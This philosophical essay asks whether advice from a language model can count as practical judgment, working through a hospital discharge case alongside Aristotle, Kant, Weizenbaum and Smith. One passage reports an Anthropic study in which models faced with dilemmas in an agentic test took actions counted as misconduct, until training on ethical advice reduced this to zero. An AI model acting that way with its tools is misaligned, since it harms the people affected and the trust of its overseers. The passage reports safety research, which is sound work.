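# Can AI Outputs Count as Practical Judgment?

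## What separates a sound output from a practical judgment

A practical judgment settles what to do in a particular situation when general rules do not. Doctors, judges and parents make such judgments every day, and philosophers since Aristotle have asked what they require besides a correct answer. People now bring moral and practical questions to language models, and the answers are often as sound as an experienced person's. According to one argument, such an answer is still not a practical judgment, because the model does not perceive what matters in the situation, weigh it in light of experience or accept responsibility for the result.

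### The discharge case

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to advise on discharging patients. The hospital has tried it on 100 past cases, and in 95 its advice agreed with an experienced panel's. Today the model receives the file of an 82-year-old woman who came in with pneumonia. The infection has cleared, she walks to the bathroom alone, and on every clinical measure she is fit to go home. She lives with her husband, her only carer, who handles the meals and her tablets, and someone has ticked the form's box for support at home. Further down, in the free text, a nurse has written that the husband visited that morning and twice asked what day it was.

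No hospital rule covers that line. The patient meets the rule on clinical fitness and, because she has a carer, the rule on home support. Her husband's question may mean nothing, since he is old, has probably slept badly, and it is easy to lose track of days in hospital. But he is in charge of her tablets, and the question may mean he cannot tell whether she has had today's. Philosophers would call his apparent confusion a morally relevant feature, a fact that counts for or against an action. A good ward sister would probably keep the patient another night and find someone to talk to him.

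Here are three things the system might do:

- *Missed.* It advises discharge, and notes that the patient has a carer at home.
- *Friday.* It advises against discharge, because today is Friday and patients over 80 who leave this hospital on a Friday often come back within the week. It does not mention the husband.
- *Cited.* It advises against discharge, gives the husband's repeated question as the reason, and suggests that someone assess him before she goes home.

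The output labeled Missed is bad advice, which is clear without any philosophy. Friday gives the verdict the panel would have given, but for a reason unrelated to the trouble in this patient's home. By that reasoning, she would have gone home if she had recovered by Tuesday. Cited is the hard case, because a good clinician might have written the same words. If there is still a reason not to call it a judgment, that reason must be something other than its wording.

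### How a language model arrives at its advice

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context of tokens w₁ to wₜ, here the patient's file and the request for advice, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next: P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ). The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the finished answer as a random walk on a graph, with tokens as the points and learned probabilities as the paths between them.

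Developers first shape the probabilities by training the network on text, adjusting it so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. A network with only this training makes a poor adviser. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without further tuning. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

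Further training turns this into something a hospital could use, and Lambert distinguishes three methods. In the first, developers show the network requests paired with good answers, and it learns the form of an answer. In the second, they collect people's preferences between answers and train another network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a person prefers an answer that scores two points higher about 88 percent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher scores. In the third, the language model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from such later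 training and from giving models more computing power while they answer, which often means that a model writes out pages of working before it gives its advice.

No program can check whether the woman should go home, so training a model to give this kind of advice depends heavily on examples and ratings. If raters compare Missed and Cited and prefer Cited, training makes answers like Cited more probable for this file and similar ones. Developers also train for moral advice directly. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described on its Alignment Science Blog how it trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. Afterwards the rate of misconduct fell to zero in a test where the model itself faced a dilemma and could act on it through software tools. This surprised the researchers because the training conversations contained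 no such actions, and it shows that the network had learned more than a stock of phrases for one kind of conversation.

An answer is *statistically reasonable* if a system trained on data produced it and that system's answers are usually as sound as a competent person's. The 95 agreements out of 100 give some support to that description of the hospital's system, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 89 and 98 percent, even assuming that future patients resemble past ones. The strength of the support also depends on how hard the cases were. If the panel favoured discharge in 90 of them, a program that always printed "discharge" would have scored 90. And because the hospital counted only verdicts, Friday and Cited would have scored the same. Calling the advice statistically reasonable describes the system's track record, but leaves open whether the advice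 is right for this woman and how the system reached it.

### The argument in steps

1. An answer is a practical judgment only if whoever gives it perceives what matters in the situation, weighs it in the light of experience, and accepts responsibility for the result.
2. The system does not perceive what matters in the situation.
3. The system does not weigh what matters in the light of experience.
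4. The system does not accept responsibility for the result.
5. Therefore the system's answer is not a practical judgment, however sound it is.

The conclusion follows from premise 1 together with any one of premises 2, 3 and 4. A critic therefore has to deal with every condition, while a defender who loses the disputes about perception and experience can still win on responsibility. The conclusion does not imply that the advice is bad or that the hospital should stop using it, since a tool such as a thermometer can be useful without judging anything.

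The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, and a good defence of that premise has to show why the three conditions matter. Building them into the meaning of the word "judgment" would make the argument safe, but we would learn nothing about hospitals from it. A better defence might be, for example, that only someone who meets the conditions can cope with a case unlike any before it, or that a patient is owed a decision that somebody will answer for. Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the settled ability to deliberate and decide well about how to act, supports this kind of defence, as does Kant's account of judgment and duty.

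Critics can answer each condition in either of two ways, and they may answer perception one way and responsibility the other. They can deny that judgment requires the condition. A consultant who makes the right call about the husband and then denies any part in it when the family complains has behaved badly, but it is not obvious that she failed to judge. Perhaps we want people who judge to accept responsibility, even though accepting it is not part of judging. Critics can also accept the condition and argue that the system meets it. In Cited, the system picked out the one line that mattered from a long file in which nobody had flagged it, and a critic may fairly ask what more noticing requires. Whether judgment requires a condition is a question about a concept, which no experiment on language models will settle. Whether the system meets the condition does call for experiments, but only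 once the parties agree on what would count as perceiving or accepting responsibility, and often they do not.

Premises 2 to 4 also need a time frame. If they are only about the systems a hospital can buy today, next year's design could refute them. To cover any possible system, they need a reason why no machine could ever perceive, learn from experience or answer for what it does. A poor test result supports only the narrower claim about today's systems.

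Quattrociocchi and colleagues stand somewhere between the two. They divide human judgment into seven stages and match each with a machine counterpart. Where a person makes sense of a scene, the model cuts text into tokens; where a person draws on remembered episodes, the model matches patterns; where a person judges by values, the model predicts probabilities. They argue that, for any system of this design, more data and parameters refine the predictions without changing the kind of process. But the comparison is slightly uneven because it describes people by what they achieve and models by their underlying mechanism. Describing human judgment as neurons firing would make it look just as empty. The model certainly outputs a probability distribution, but that does not settle what the network computes to produce it. It may represent something like the fact that a man who loses track of days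 makes an unreliable carer, or it may rely only on how often the phrases appear together.

### Weizenbaum on judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same distinction in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). Ten years earlier, he had published ELIZA, a program that found keywords in a typed sentence and used them to form a reply, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, recounts that Weizenbaum was startled when people became emotionally involved with it.

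Weizenbaum makes two claims in the book that are hard to reconcile. In a passage reproduced in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he denies that "judgment" is the proper word for a computer's decision, since the machine reaches it by logic alone and could have reached no other. Later he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but objects that nobody ought to give them such tasks. He writes that they may even decide correctly in some cases, though "always and necessarily" on bases that nobody ought to accept.

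The remark about logic no longer holds up well, because a language model that samples its tokens may give different advice on the same file twice. A random draw is no closer to judgment than a fixed calculation is, and Weizenbaum anticipated this too when he likened the machine's verdicts to a sophisticated way of flipping coins. His complaint about unacceptable bases is still relevant. It fits Friday exactly, since the verdict is correct but the patient's daughter would be right to reject the basis for it. It is less clear that the complaint fits Cited, where almost anybody would accept the stated basis, so the word "necessarily" needs a defence.

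In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to the AI pioneer's hostile review, Weizenbaum set no upper bound on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that computers acquire their knowledge of the world through a different "socialization" from ours, so their intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. In a passage included in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*, he applied this to whatever intelligence computers may attain "now or in the future", which makes it a claim about any possible system. The inference looks too quick. A different socialization implies that a computer's understanding will differ somewhere, but not necessarily in its sense of what a confused husband means for his wife's safety. Language models also learn from an immense written record of human life, a sort of socialization that Weizenbaum had no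 occasion to consider, although reading about illness is plainly not the same as nursing someone through it.

He also did not think that people always judge. He took the contrast between judgment and calculation partly from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that government policy makers "did not judge; they calculated". By that standard, a tired registrar who discharges patients by the tick boxes is calculating, as the system in Missed does, so the distinction applies among hospital staff as well as between staff and machine.

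In the review *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus (1979) sympathised with the book's attack on calculation but wondered what concept of judgment was supposed to replace it. Angus warned that unless this concept is given some content of its own, the alternative to calculation is faith in something undefined. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, drew on computer science to address Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that no human was any longer responsible for the machine's output. Buchanan treated this as a design problem, arguing that a manager may be able to accept responsibility for a program's output if the program can explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. On that view, the program doesn't need to judge, because a competent person judges with its help and stays willing to override it.

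### Smith on reckoning and judgment

The fullest modern statement comes from Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025), who taught philosophy and computer science at the University of Toronto. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he gave the concept of judgment the content that Angus had found lacking in Weizenbaum.

Smith begins with what he calls registration, the way a mind divides the world into objects, properties and relations. Early AI researchers took the division as given and wrote rules for the resulting symbols. Smith thinks the world comes with no such division. Paul Taylor's London Review of Books essay *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate* (2021) retells Smith's best illustration. The islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario have crisp outlines on a map, but in an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is hard to tell where an island ends or even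 how many there are. Neural networks do better than the old rule systems because they work on something closer to the photograph. Smith still calls what both kinds of system do *reckoning*. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes a passage that describes reckoning as the manipulation of representations by a system that does not understand what they are about and cannot hold them to account.

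Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, repeats a definition of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a seminar abstract for the Santa Fe Institute, Smith added that judgment must be accountable to the situation. He set out the requirements in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article for Scientific American's blog network. A system with judgment must direct itself to the world, not just to its inputs. It must be able to tell appearance from reality and defer to reality when the two conflict. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, rather than believe it. The system must also be ready to revise the categories it thinks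 in. Finally, something must be at stake for the system. It has to "give a damn", a phrase Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland.

These demands overlap considerably with the three conditions in premise 1. They also show that the ticked box for home support in the discharge case is itself a registration, one that no longer fits the world on this morning. Someone with judgment stops relying on the box and attends to the husband. Smith makes a related point about why we leave childcare to adults. A child who has let a disaster happen may protest that it did everything it was told, but this misses the point because "Not everything that is important can be said."

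In Cited, the system's advice also departs from the box. Smith would still call it reckoning, for the reason his USB stick example shows. If a user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in the drive, and a trickster swaps the stick at the last moment, the computer copies the file anyway. It cannot distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick the user had in mind. Similarly, the hospital's system would advise on whatever file arrived under the woman's name, even another patient's. A doctor with the wrong file might be fooled too. She could walk to the bed and check, but a system with access to records and cameras could also make checks of its own, so this difference depends on present equipment. Smith also insists that the check must matter to whoever makes it, and more equipment would not obviously help with that. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence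 by Brian Cantwell Smith*, suggests that what a machine lacks may be less a better brain than a body to suffer the consequences. He also reports that Smith did not rule out genuinely intelligent machines in principle. Smith limited his claim to existing and proposed approaches.

Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's, thinks the claim still holds for language models, which in her view have no self for which anything could be at stake. She counts gold medals in mathematics, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning. If the distinction concerns the stance behind an answer, no answer, however good, can show that a machine is judging rather than reckoning, and defenders of the distinction should explain what could.

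Keer similarly complained that she could not tell when Smith was describing a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory. The USB example is fairly exact, but elsewhere he likens judgment to *phronesis*, Greek for practical wisdom, and brings in prudence and even virtue. Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to hear more about people who lack judgment, since Smith's remedy is to put human judgment back into the process, and racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in software. Hauser also observed that algorithms now create part of the reality to which a judge is supposed to defer, such as credit scores. He notes, too, that Smith distrusted explainable AI because explaining a network in our terms means reducing its fine-grained patterns to the coarse categories that caused the trouble. If Smith is right about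 that, Buchanan's manager accepts responsibility based on an explanation that leaves out much of what produced the advice.

Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, and that they would become so impressed by reckoning that they would expect no more from one another. Taylor doubts that the standard is fair. A computer can play superhuman chess without any notion of what chess is, or that there is a world to play it in. Smith held that driving safely through a city would take judgment, but Taylor thinks it at least possible that careful engineering could make a car safe enough even if it does not really know what it is doing. The same could be true on the ward. If the system detects a husband's confusion more often than tired registrars do, patients have good reason to want its advice. A defender of premise 1 can accept this without calling the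 advice a judgment.

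## Aristotle on practical wisdom

Aristotle gives the fullest ancient account of practical wisdom, the *phronesis* to which Smith likened judgment, in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written about 350 BC. Some translators call it "prudence". Scholars cite the work by the pages, columns and lines of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century Greek edition, so 1105a22 means line 22 of the first column on page 1105. The case against machine judgment draws on a few passages in the work, some of which support it better than others.

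### The grammarian and the just person

Aristotle thinks people become just by doing just actions, as harpists learn by playing the harp. This raises a puzzle, because anyone who does just actions would seem to be just already. Aristotle begins his answer, in *Nicomachean Ethics* 2.4, with an example from grammar. A person can produce something grammatical by chance or by following someone else's instructions (1105a22–23), but he is a grammarian only if he produces it from his own grammatical knowledge.

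A language model does fairly well on this test. It writes grammatical sentences too reliably for them to be the result of chance, and nobody dictates them. The model is closer to the grammarian than to a child repeating a phrase, though "knowledge" may be the wrong word for what it has learned.

A shoe is well made if it has the right qualities, whatever the shoemaker was like. But Aristotle says a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, decides on it for its own sake, and does it from a firm and unchanging state of character (1105a31–33). A craft requires only the knowledge, which matters little for virtue. A man who returns a deposit unwillingly, out of fear, does what is just only coincidentally (1135b4–8).

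Aristotle still calls an action just when it is the sort that a just person would do (1105b5–7), and treats the agent's state as a separate question. This allows a machine to give exactly the advice a wise person would give. A hospital checks for roughly this when it compares a system's verdicts with a panel's. The three conditions are also about acting virtuously, which is not obviously the same as judging. To connect the two, Aristotle needs the claim that nobody has practical wisdom without good character, which he defends only in Book 6.

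### Neither science nor craft

In Book 6, Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a state that grasps the truth by reasoning and concerns action and what is good or bad for human beings. He reaches this definition partly by elimination. Practical wisdom cannot be science, because science demonstrates what could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about that. It cannot be a craft either. Crafts do deal with things that could be otherwise, but the goal of a craft is its product, whereas good action is its own goal (1140b6–7).

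Aristotle also distinguishes craft from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate and accidental errors (1140b22–24). A teacher who misspells a word on purpose, to check that the class is paying attention, is a better speller than a pupil who misspells it by accident, but in practical wisdom someone who does wrong on purpose is worse than someone who does it by mistake. Aristotle lays the groundwork for this point in Book 5, where he observes that the same capacity can produce contrary results, while a state such as health produces only healthy activity (1129a11–17).

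By this test, a language model that argues for or against a course of action at the user's request looks like a craftsman. The result is less clear for a model trained to be unwilling to give advice it represents as harmful. A barrister also argues either side, and nobody concludes that she cannot judge. But she presumably has her own view of the case, and it is hard to know whether the model has anything similar.

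Ganz (2026) argues in *Reason v. Rule* that AI is craft turned into a thing, and that since it cannot have practical wisdom, it cannot deliberate about human goods. He explains craft (*techne*) as a set of procedures or fixed rules, which is narrower than Aristotle's idea. Aristotle uses doctors and navigators as examples of people who have no fixed answers and must consider what suits the occasion (1104a3–10). He also says that it is easy to know about honey, wine, hellebore, burning and cutting, but that knowing how, for whom and when to use them to produce health takes everything it takes to be a doctor (1137a13–17). So a system may cope well with irregular cases and still have only a craft, because craft and practical wisdom differ in what each is for.

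### Particulars and the eye of experience

Practical wisdom must include knowledge of particulars, because every action is a particular. Aristotle's example is diet. A man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome (1141b16–21).

Aristotle relies on the same thought in Book 5 to explain equity, the correction of law. A law has to be universal, but on some matters no universal rule is correct, so the legislator settles for what is usually correct (1137b13–16). When the rule does not fit a case, a fair-minded person decides as the legislator would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. Philosophers now use the term "uncodifiability" for the claim that no finite set of rules states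 what a good judge would decide in every case.

Uncodifiability is a much stronger objection to a program made of rules written in advance than to a trained network, which can pick up distinctions that nobody has put into words. Mario De Caro, a philosopher at Roma Tre University, draws on this point in his abstract for *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025), a University of Gdańsk conference on practical wisdom. He thinks that an ethics that starts from the specifics of each situation suits data-driven AI rather well. Aristotle's lead rule is itself an instrument, and it follows the stone closely without any knowledge of building.

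Experience matters because particulars become familiar only with time. Aristotle observes that young people can be good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom (1142a11–16). The objects of mathematics exist by abstraction, so a clever boy can grasp them at once. In subjects whose principles come from experience, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language" (1142a20). Aristotle is describing people who have not yet lived long enough, so applying the phrase to language models would require a separate argument about whether training can replace experience. Elsewhere in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that the young also make poor students of political questions because they follow their feelings (1095a4–8), a reason that hardly applies to a machine.

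Experience supplies a kind of perception. Reasoning about what to do must stop at a particular act, and we grasp the particular by a perception that Aristotle distinguishes from seeing colours or hearing sounds. He likens it to the way we perceive that the figure in front of us is a triangle (1142a25–30). The lines are difficult, and he adds that this is perception rather than practical wisdom, which suggests that seeing what is there is not yet deciding well about it. He is clearer in an earlier remark on anger in Book 4, where he writes that it is not easy to state in general how far someone may go before he deserves blame, because the judgment depends on particular cases and we make it by perception (1126b2–4).

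In chapter 11 of *Book 6*, Aristotle concludes that we should attend to the undemonstrated sayings of experienced and older people as much as to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye with which they see correctly (1143b11–14). This counts against denying judgment to an AI system merely because it cannot prove that its advice is right, since an old nurse may not be able to prove that hers is either. But Aristotle would trust the nurse because of the life she has led, and an AI system would need a track record in place of that life.

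### Cleverness and character

Aristotle uses "cleverness" (*deinotes*) for the ability to find and carry out the means to whatever goal we have set. We praise it if the goal is noble, and it is ruthlessness if the goal is bad. A poisoner may have as much of it as a good physician. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and virtue, because what Aristotle calls the "eye of the soul" does not reach its proper state without virtue (1144a29–31). Practical reasoning starts from a premise of the form "since the goal, what is best, is such and such", and vice distorts our view of that premise. He concludes that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good (1144a36).

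Virtue also depends on practical wisdom. Children and animals have natural dispositions toward courage or fairness, but without intelligence these can do damage, and Aristotle compares them to a strong body that stumbles because it cannot see (1144b8–12). Good deliberation also requires more than a right conclusion. Someone can work out what he ought to do through a syllogism with a false middle term, and Aristotle does not count this as excellence in deliberation (1142b22–26). The advice labeled Friday in the discharge case comes close to this, although its premise about readmissions may be irrelevant rather than false.

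Most people who have used a language model would grant it some cleverness, but the dispute is over ends. *Virtue in the Machine* (Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati, 2025) argues that in fields such as border control and healthcare somebody has to define a system's ultimate goal in advance, because the system cannot deliberate about its goals as people do. This contrast is weaker than it appears, because people do not deliberate about their first ends from nothing. According to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, we get our starting points from being well brought up (1095b4–8), and the habits we acquire in youth are all-important (1103b23–25). If having ends shaped by someone else disqualified an agent from practical judgment, it would also disqualify everyone raised by other people.

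Aristotle's remarks on desire give a defender more support. In Book 6, chapter 2, he says that a good choice requires both true reasoning and right desire, and that intellect by itself moves nothing (1139a22–36). On this view, working out that an old man would be safer in hospital is only part of choosing well, since one must also want him to be safe. A critic can reply that a trained model has something that works like a desire, because it steers its answers toward some outcomes and away from others. But a thermostat also steers toward an outcome, and Aristotle requires more than that. He takes the pleasure or pain that people feel at their actions as the sign of their character (1104b3–8), and a model's advice does not show whether it has such feelings.

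Aristotle also asks why, if practical wisdom is useful for becoming good, we should not just obey someone who has it. He notes that we want to be healthy but do not all study medicine (1143b30–33). His main reply is that a person can do everything the laws require, unwillingly or for some unrelated reason, without being just, because a good person chooses such acts for their own sake (1144a13–20). This explains why I might want wisdom for myself, but it is less clear why my doctor's adviser should need it if the advice is good.

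### Judging without commanding

The tenth chapter of *Book 6* bears more directly on advisers than any of this. There Aristotle describes *synesis*, which translators render as "understanding" or "discernment". It concerns the same matters as practical wisdom, the ones people question and deliberate about. But practical wisdom is prescriptive, since its end is what one ought to do or not do, while understanding "only judges" (1143a8–10). We exercise understanding when we judge soundly what someone else says about such matters. Having it is not the same as having or acquiring practical wisdom.

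Suppose a woman plans to move her widowed father into a care home near her own house. A friend points out that the move would take him away from the only people he still talks to. The friend has judged the plan well, but she hasn't settled anything, because the decision isn't hers. If the woman types the same plan into a language model and gets the same remark, could the model have understanding in Aristotle's sense without having practical wisdom?

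This is attractive for three reasons. Aristotle does not mention firm character or choosing acts for their own sake in the chapter. He describes using opinion to judge what another person says, and a language model receives another person's words. An adviser, whose job is to leave the decision to someone else, also does not need to command.

One difficulty comes from the next chapter, where Aristotle observes that we credit the same people with judgment, understanding and practical wisdom, since all of these deal with particulars (1143a25–31). This may be true only of people, whose lives tend to supply these abilities together, and a machine might have one without the others. The claim about virtue raises a more serious difficulty. To see that the daughter's plan is bad, one has to know what a good old age would be for her father. If vice hides such things from us, sound understanding needs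 good character nearly as much as practical wisdom does. One could answer that understanding needs a correct view of the end but no attachment to it. A bitter old social worker may see accurately what would be best for the father and no longer care whether it happens. Aristotle would probably expect the social worker to stop seeing this clearly in time, but he does not argue for that here.

If the answer holds, a system could be more than a tool but less than a full judge. It could assess practical questions soundly, and for the right reasons, without ever giving a practical judgment, because a practical judgment settles what to do. But the same would then be true of the friend and of any consultant who gives a second opinion, and we would normally say that the consultant exercises practical judgment even when the patient's own doctor decides. An Aristotelian can reply that the consultant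 is able to command and is holding back, whereas the system can only assess.

The hospital could add the other mode by letting the system's advice trigger the discharge order automatically. This would be a command in the outward sense, but the system would still reach its answer in the same way. For Aristotle, a command comes from reasoning joined to desire. In Book 5 he allows that inanimate things kill in a sense, as do hands and servants acting on someone else's order (1136b29–31), but he does not say that they do injustice.

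### Decision or action

In some psychologists' theories, practical wisdom both commands an action and carries it out. James Brown's abstract for the University of Gdańsk conference lists four functions in the neo-Aristotelian model of Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers: perceiving what matters morally, bringing reason into one's emotions, holding a general picture of the good life, and adjudicating between virtues that conflict. The model's proponents say it can explain how people get from knowing what is right to doing it. *Does Practical Wisdom Solve the Moral Knowledge-Action Gap?* (2026) objects that the model gives practical wisdom an action component that Aristotle did not. On the paper's reading, practical wisdom ends in *prohairesis*, a reasoned decision, and social circumstances help determine whether the person acts on it.

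The text allows both views, and the translations differ accordingly. In the definition at 1140b5, W. D. Ross's translation has a "capacity to act", while the one in *Book 6* has a disposition "having to do with action". In Book 7 Aristotle says that a person has practical wisdom not only by knowing but by being able to act (1152a8–9), which favours the psychologists. But he is talking there about people whose own weakness stops them from doing what they know they should. Outside interference is different, because the daughter's decision to leave her father where he is would be no less wise if the landlord then sold the building.

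The dispute over whether practical wisdom ends in action or in decision affects which machines the argument excludes. If it must end in action, a system that only prints advice is excluded, while one that can book a hospital bed and cancel an ambulance might be a candidate. If it ends in decision, the ability to carry out the decision makes no difference. On either reading, it is hard to count a machine as practically wise, because Aristotle defines a decision as deliberate desire (1139a23), which again raises the question of whether a machine can desire anything.

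### Artificial phronesis

Vallor (2016), in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, lists what practical wisdom combines in a mature person, including moral perceptivity, fitting emotion, imagination, deliberation and choice. She thinks artificial agents have none of these. Her closest example is AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go, a board game with too many possible positions for any computer to search them all. She grants it narrow excellence at finding means to an end, and something like "statistically prudent choice". In Aristotle's terms, this is cleverness that usually succeeds. She adds that AlphaGo does not grasp the worldly reality of its problem and would not come to grasp it however many games it played.

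That last argument does not transfer directly to language models. A record of Go games contains only stones on a board, but the text that language models learn from includes many accounts of illness, marriage and regret. Anyone who thinks more text is as useless as more games has to show why. However, Vallor's list also includes fitting emotion, and it is not obvious that training on more text would produce it.

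Vallor compares the attempt to build practical wisdom to designing a legal aid program to the standard of a Supreme Court justice. She still defends the project as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides us although we do not expect to reach it. She thinks artificial phronesis is materially unrealizable for the foreseeable future, but that keeping it in mind helps engineers criticise designs that are too rigid or reductive. John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, uses "artificial phronesis" to mean a functional equivalent of practical wisdom. He takes no position on whether machines will ever have it, but holds that they would need it to be moral agents on a level with human beings. Because the equivalence is functional, a machine can qualify by doing what practical wisdom does, whereas Aristotle also cares about the state from which the agent acts.

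De Caro is more hopeful. In the University of Gdańsk abstract, he treats practical wisdom as a set of skills: moral perception, moral deliberation, moral motivation and the regulation of emotion. Since AI does not have emotions, at least not yet, he proposes building artificial wisdom on the first three. This gives engineers a place to start, but the proposal is weak on motivation. If caring about the right things is partly a matter of feeling pleasure and pain at them, as Aristotle thought, then a system without emotion would also lack much of moral motivation. Aristotle also said that practical wisdom is not a set of skills, because people can misuse a skill on purpose and remain skilled.

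Gounaris and colleagues avoid the problem by assessing machines from the outside. They note that Aristotle speaks of the virtue of an eye, which is to see well (1106a17–19), and argue that a low-risk system may likewise count as virtuous if it does its work well, whether or not it is "literally" moral. Moral virtue is more doubtful because it involves freedom of choice, and they do not think computation can fully capture practical wisdom. They place healthcare among the high-risk fields, where they would use Aristotelian ethics to evaluate systems but not to design or train them. This is a sensible way to inspect systems, but it treats their output as Aristotle treats a shoe, looking only at the qualities of the product, so it cannot show that a system meets the conditions he reserved for people.

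In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) would rather not build artificial judges at all. They see AI systems as intelligent tools that should help people flourish, and they propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would keep some decisions away from machines and allow appeals against others. Practical wisdom, in their view, is attuned to the details of a situation and cannot be reduced to applying rules. They also argue that human morality belongs to rational, social and mortal animals, so a being with a different nature would be neither subject to it nor attuned to it. Their examples are other animals and the Olympian gods, whose behaviour is often grotesque by human standards.

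The argument conflates being subject to a morality with being attuned to it. An anthropologist can learn what would count as an insult in a village whose customs do not bind her. Similarly, a system trained on human writing might track human morality without being subject to it. The example of the gods does not help the argument much either, since Zeus hides his affairs from Hera, which suggests that he knows what she would think of them.

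In *Implementing Wisdom*, Russo (2026) also distrusts general rules because they overlook the variety of human life. He relates morality to a person's whole life and not just to particular actions or competences. He allows that deep learning can help us understand and use practical judgment, but only if we have cultivated our own wisdom in the meantime. The machine's usefulness then depends on the user, which leaves open whether the machine has understanding in the sense of Book 6.

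### Do people meet the standard?

Vallor remarks that practical wisdom is rare even in humans, if Aristotle is correct. Aristotle claims that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues (1145a1–2), so a registrar who is careful and kind but a little cowardly with senior colleagues does not have it. Yet she makes judgments all day. If judging required practical wisdom, most human decisions would fail to count as judgments, just as AI outputs would. This seems to me a decisive objection to using Aristotle's full list of conditions as the test for judgment.

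A defender doesn't need the full list. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a harpist's function is to play the harp, and a good harpist's is to play it well (1098a9–12). A bad harpist still plays the harp. Likewise, practical wisdom is excellence in deliberating and deciding, which most people do moderately well and some do badly. The defender should therefore say that the machine doesn't decide at all, rather than that it falls short of the ideal.

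Aristotle's own use of "practical wisdom" is looser than his theory of it. He says that we credit people with practical wisdom "in some particular respect" when they have calculated well toward a good end that belongs to no craft (1140a28–30). He also reports that people ascribe it to animals that show foresight about their own lives (1141a26–28), though nobody supposes that these animals have a settled and complete moral character.

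Once firm character is no longer a condition of judging, machines are harder to exclude. A critic will say that a good advisory system also calculates well toward a good end in some particular respect. A defender could reply that the animals' foresight concerns their own lives, and a language model has no life to look after. But the registrar's best judgments are about her patients' lives, not her own. The defender therefore has to show that wanting what is good for another requires having a good of one's own, which is close to what Smith meant by "giving a damn". Aristotle assumes something like this but does not argue for it.

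Aristotle offers less support for the condition about responsibility. He does say that choice is the origin of action, and that "such an origin of action is a man" (1139b4–5). In Book 5 he ties blame to what people do voluntarily, knowing whom they affect, with what instrument and for what goal (1135a20–26). But this makes the registrar responsible for her decision whether or not she accepts responsibility for it. He never says in Book 6 that accepting responsibility is part of judging well.

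## Kant on judgment, duty and imputation

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) said much more about responsibility than Aristotle did, and philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents often appeal to him. They tend to merge three requirements that Kant set out separately. The first is the ability to apply rules to cases, which he thought no set of rules could supply. The second is acting from duty, not merely as duty requires. The third is imputation, the judgment that someone is the free author of an action and so can deserve credit or blame for it. People can meet one requirement and fail another, and perhaps machines can too.

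Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition, so 4:397 means page 397 of volume 4. For the *Critique of Pure Reason*, they cite the pages of the first edition (A) and the second (B).

### The regress of rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant calls the understanding our faculty of rules. The power of judgment is the faculty of telling whether a case stands under a given rule (A132/B171). He asks whether logic could teach us to do this, and argues that it could not. Applied to the discharge case, the argument runs as follows:

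1. The hospital has a rule that a patient may go home if she is clinically fit and has support there. To use it, the registrar must decide whether this patient has support at home.
2. Suppose she wants a rule for deciding that. The hospital writes one: a carer counts as support if he can manage the patient's tablets.
3. Now she must decide whether this husband can manage the tablets. The hospital adds that a disoriented carer cannot.
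4. She must then decide whether a man who twice asks what day it is counts as disoriented. Any further rule will be general too, and she will have to recognise this man, on this morning, as a case of it.
5. So either she never finishes, or at some point she applies a rule without another rule to tell her how.

People do manage to apply rules, so they must be able to do it without always consulting further rules. Kant calls this ability judgment, a special talent that we can practise but cannot be taught (A133/B172). A physician, judge or statesman may know the rules well enough to teach them thoroughly and still blunder in applying them, because he lacks the talent or has had too few examples and too little real practice. In a footnote, Kant adds that a lack of judgment is what we call stupidity, that it has no remedy, and that very learned people often suffer from it.

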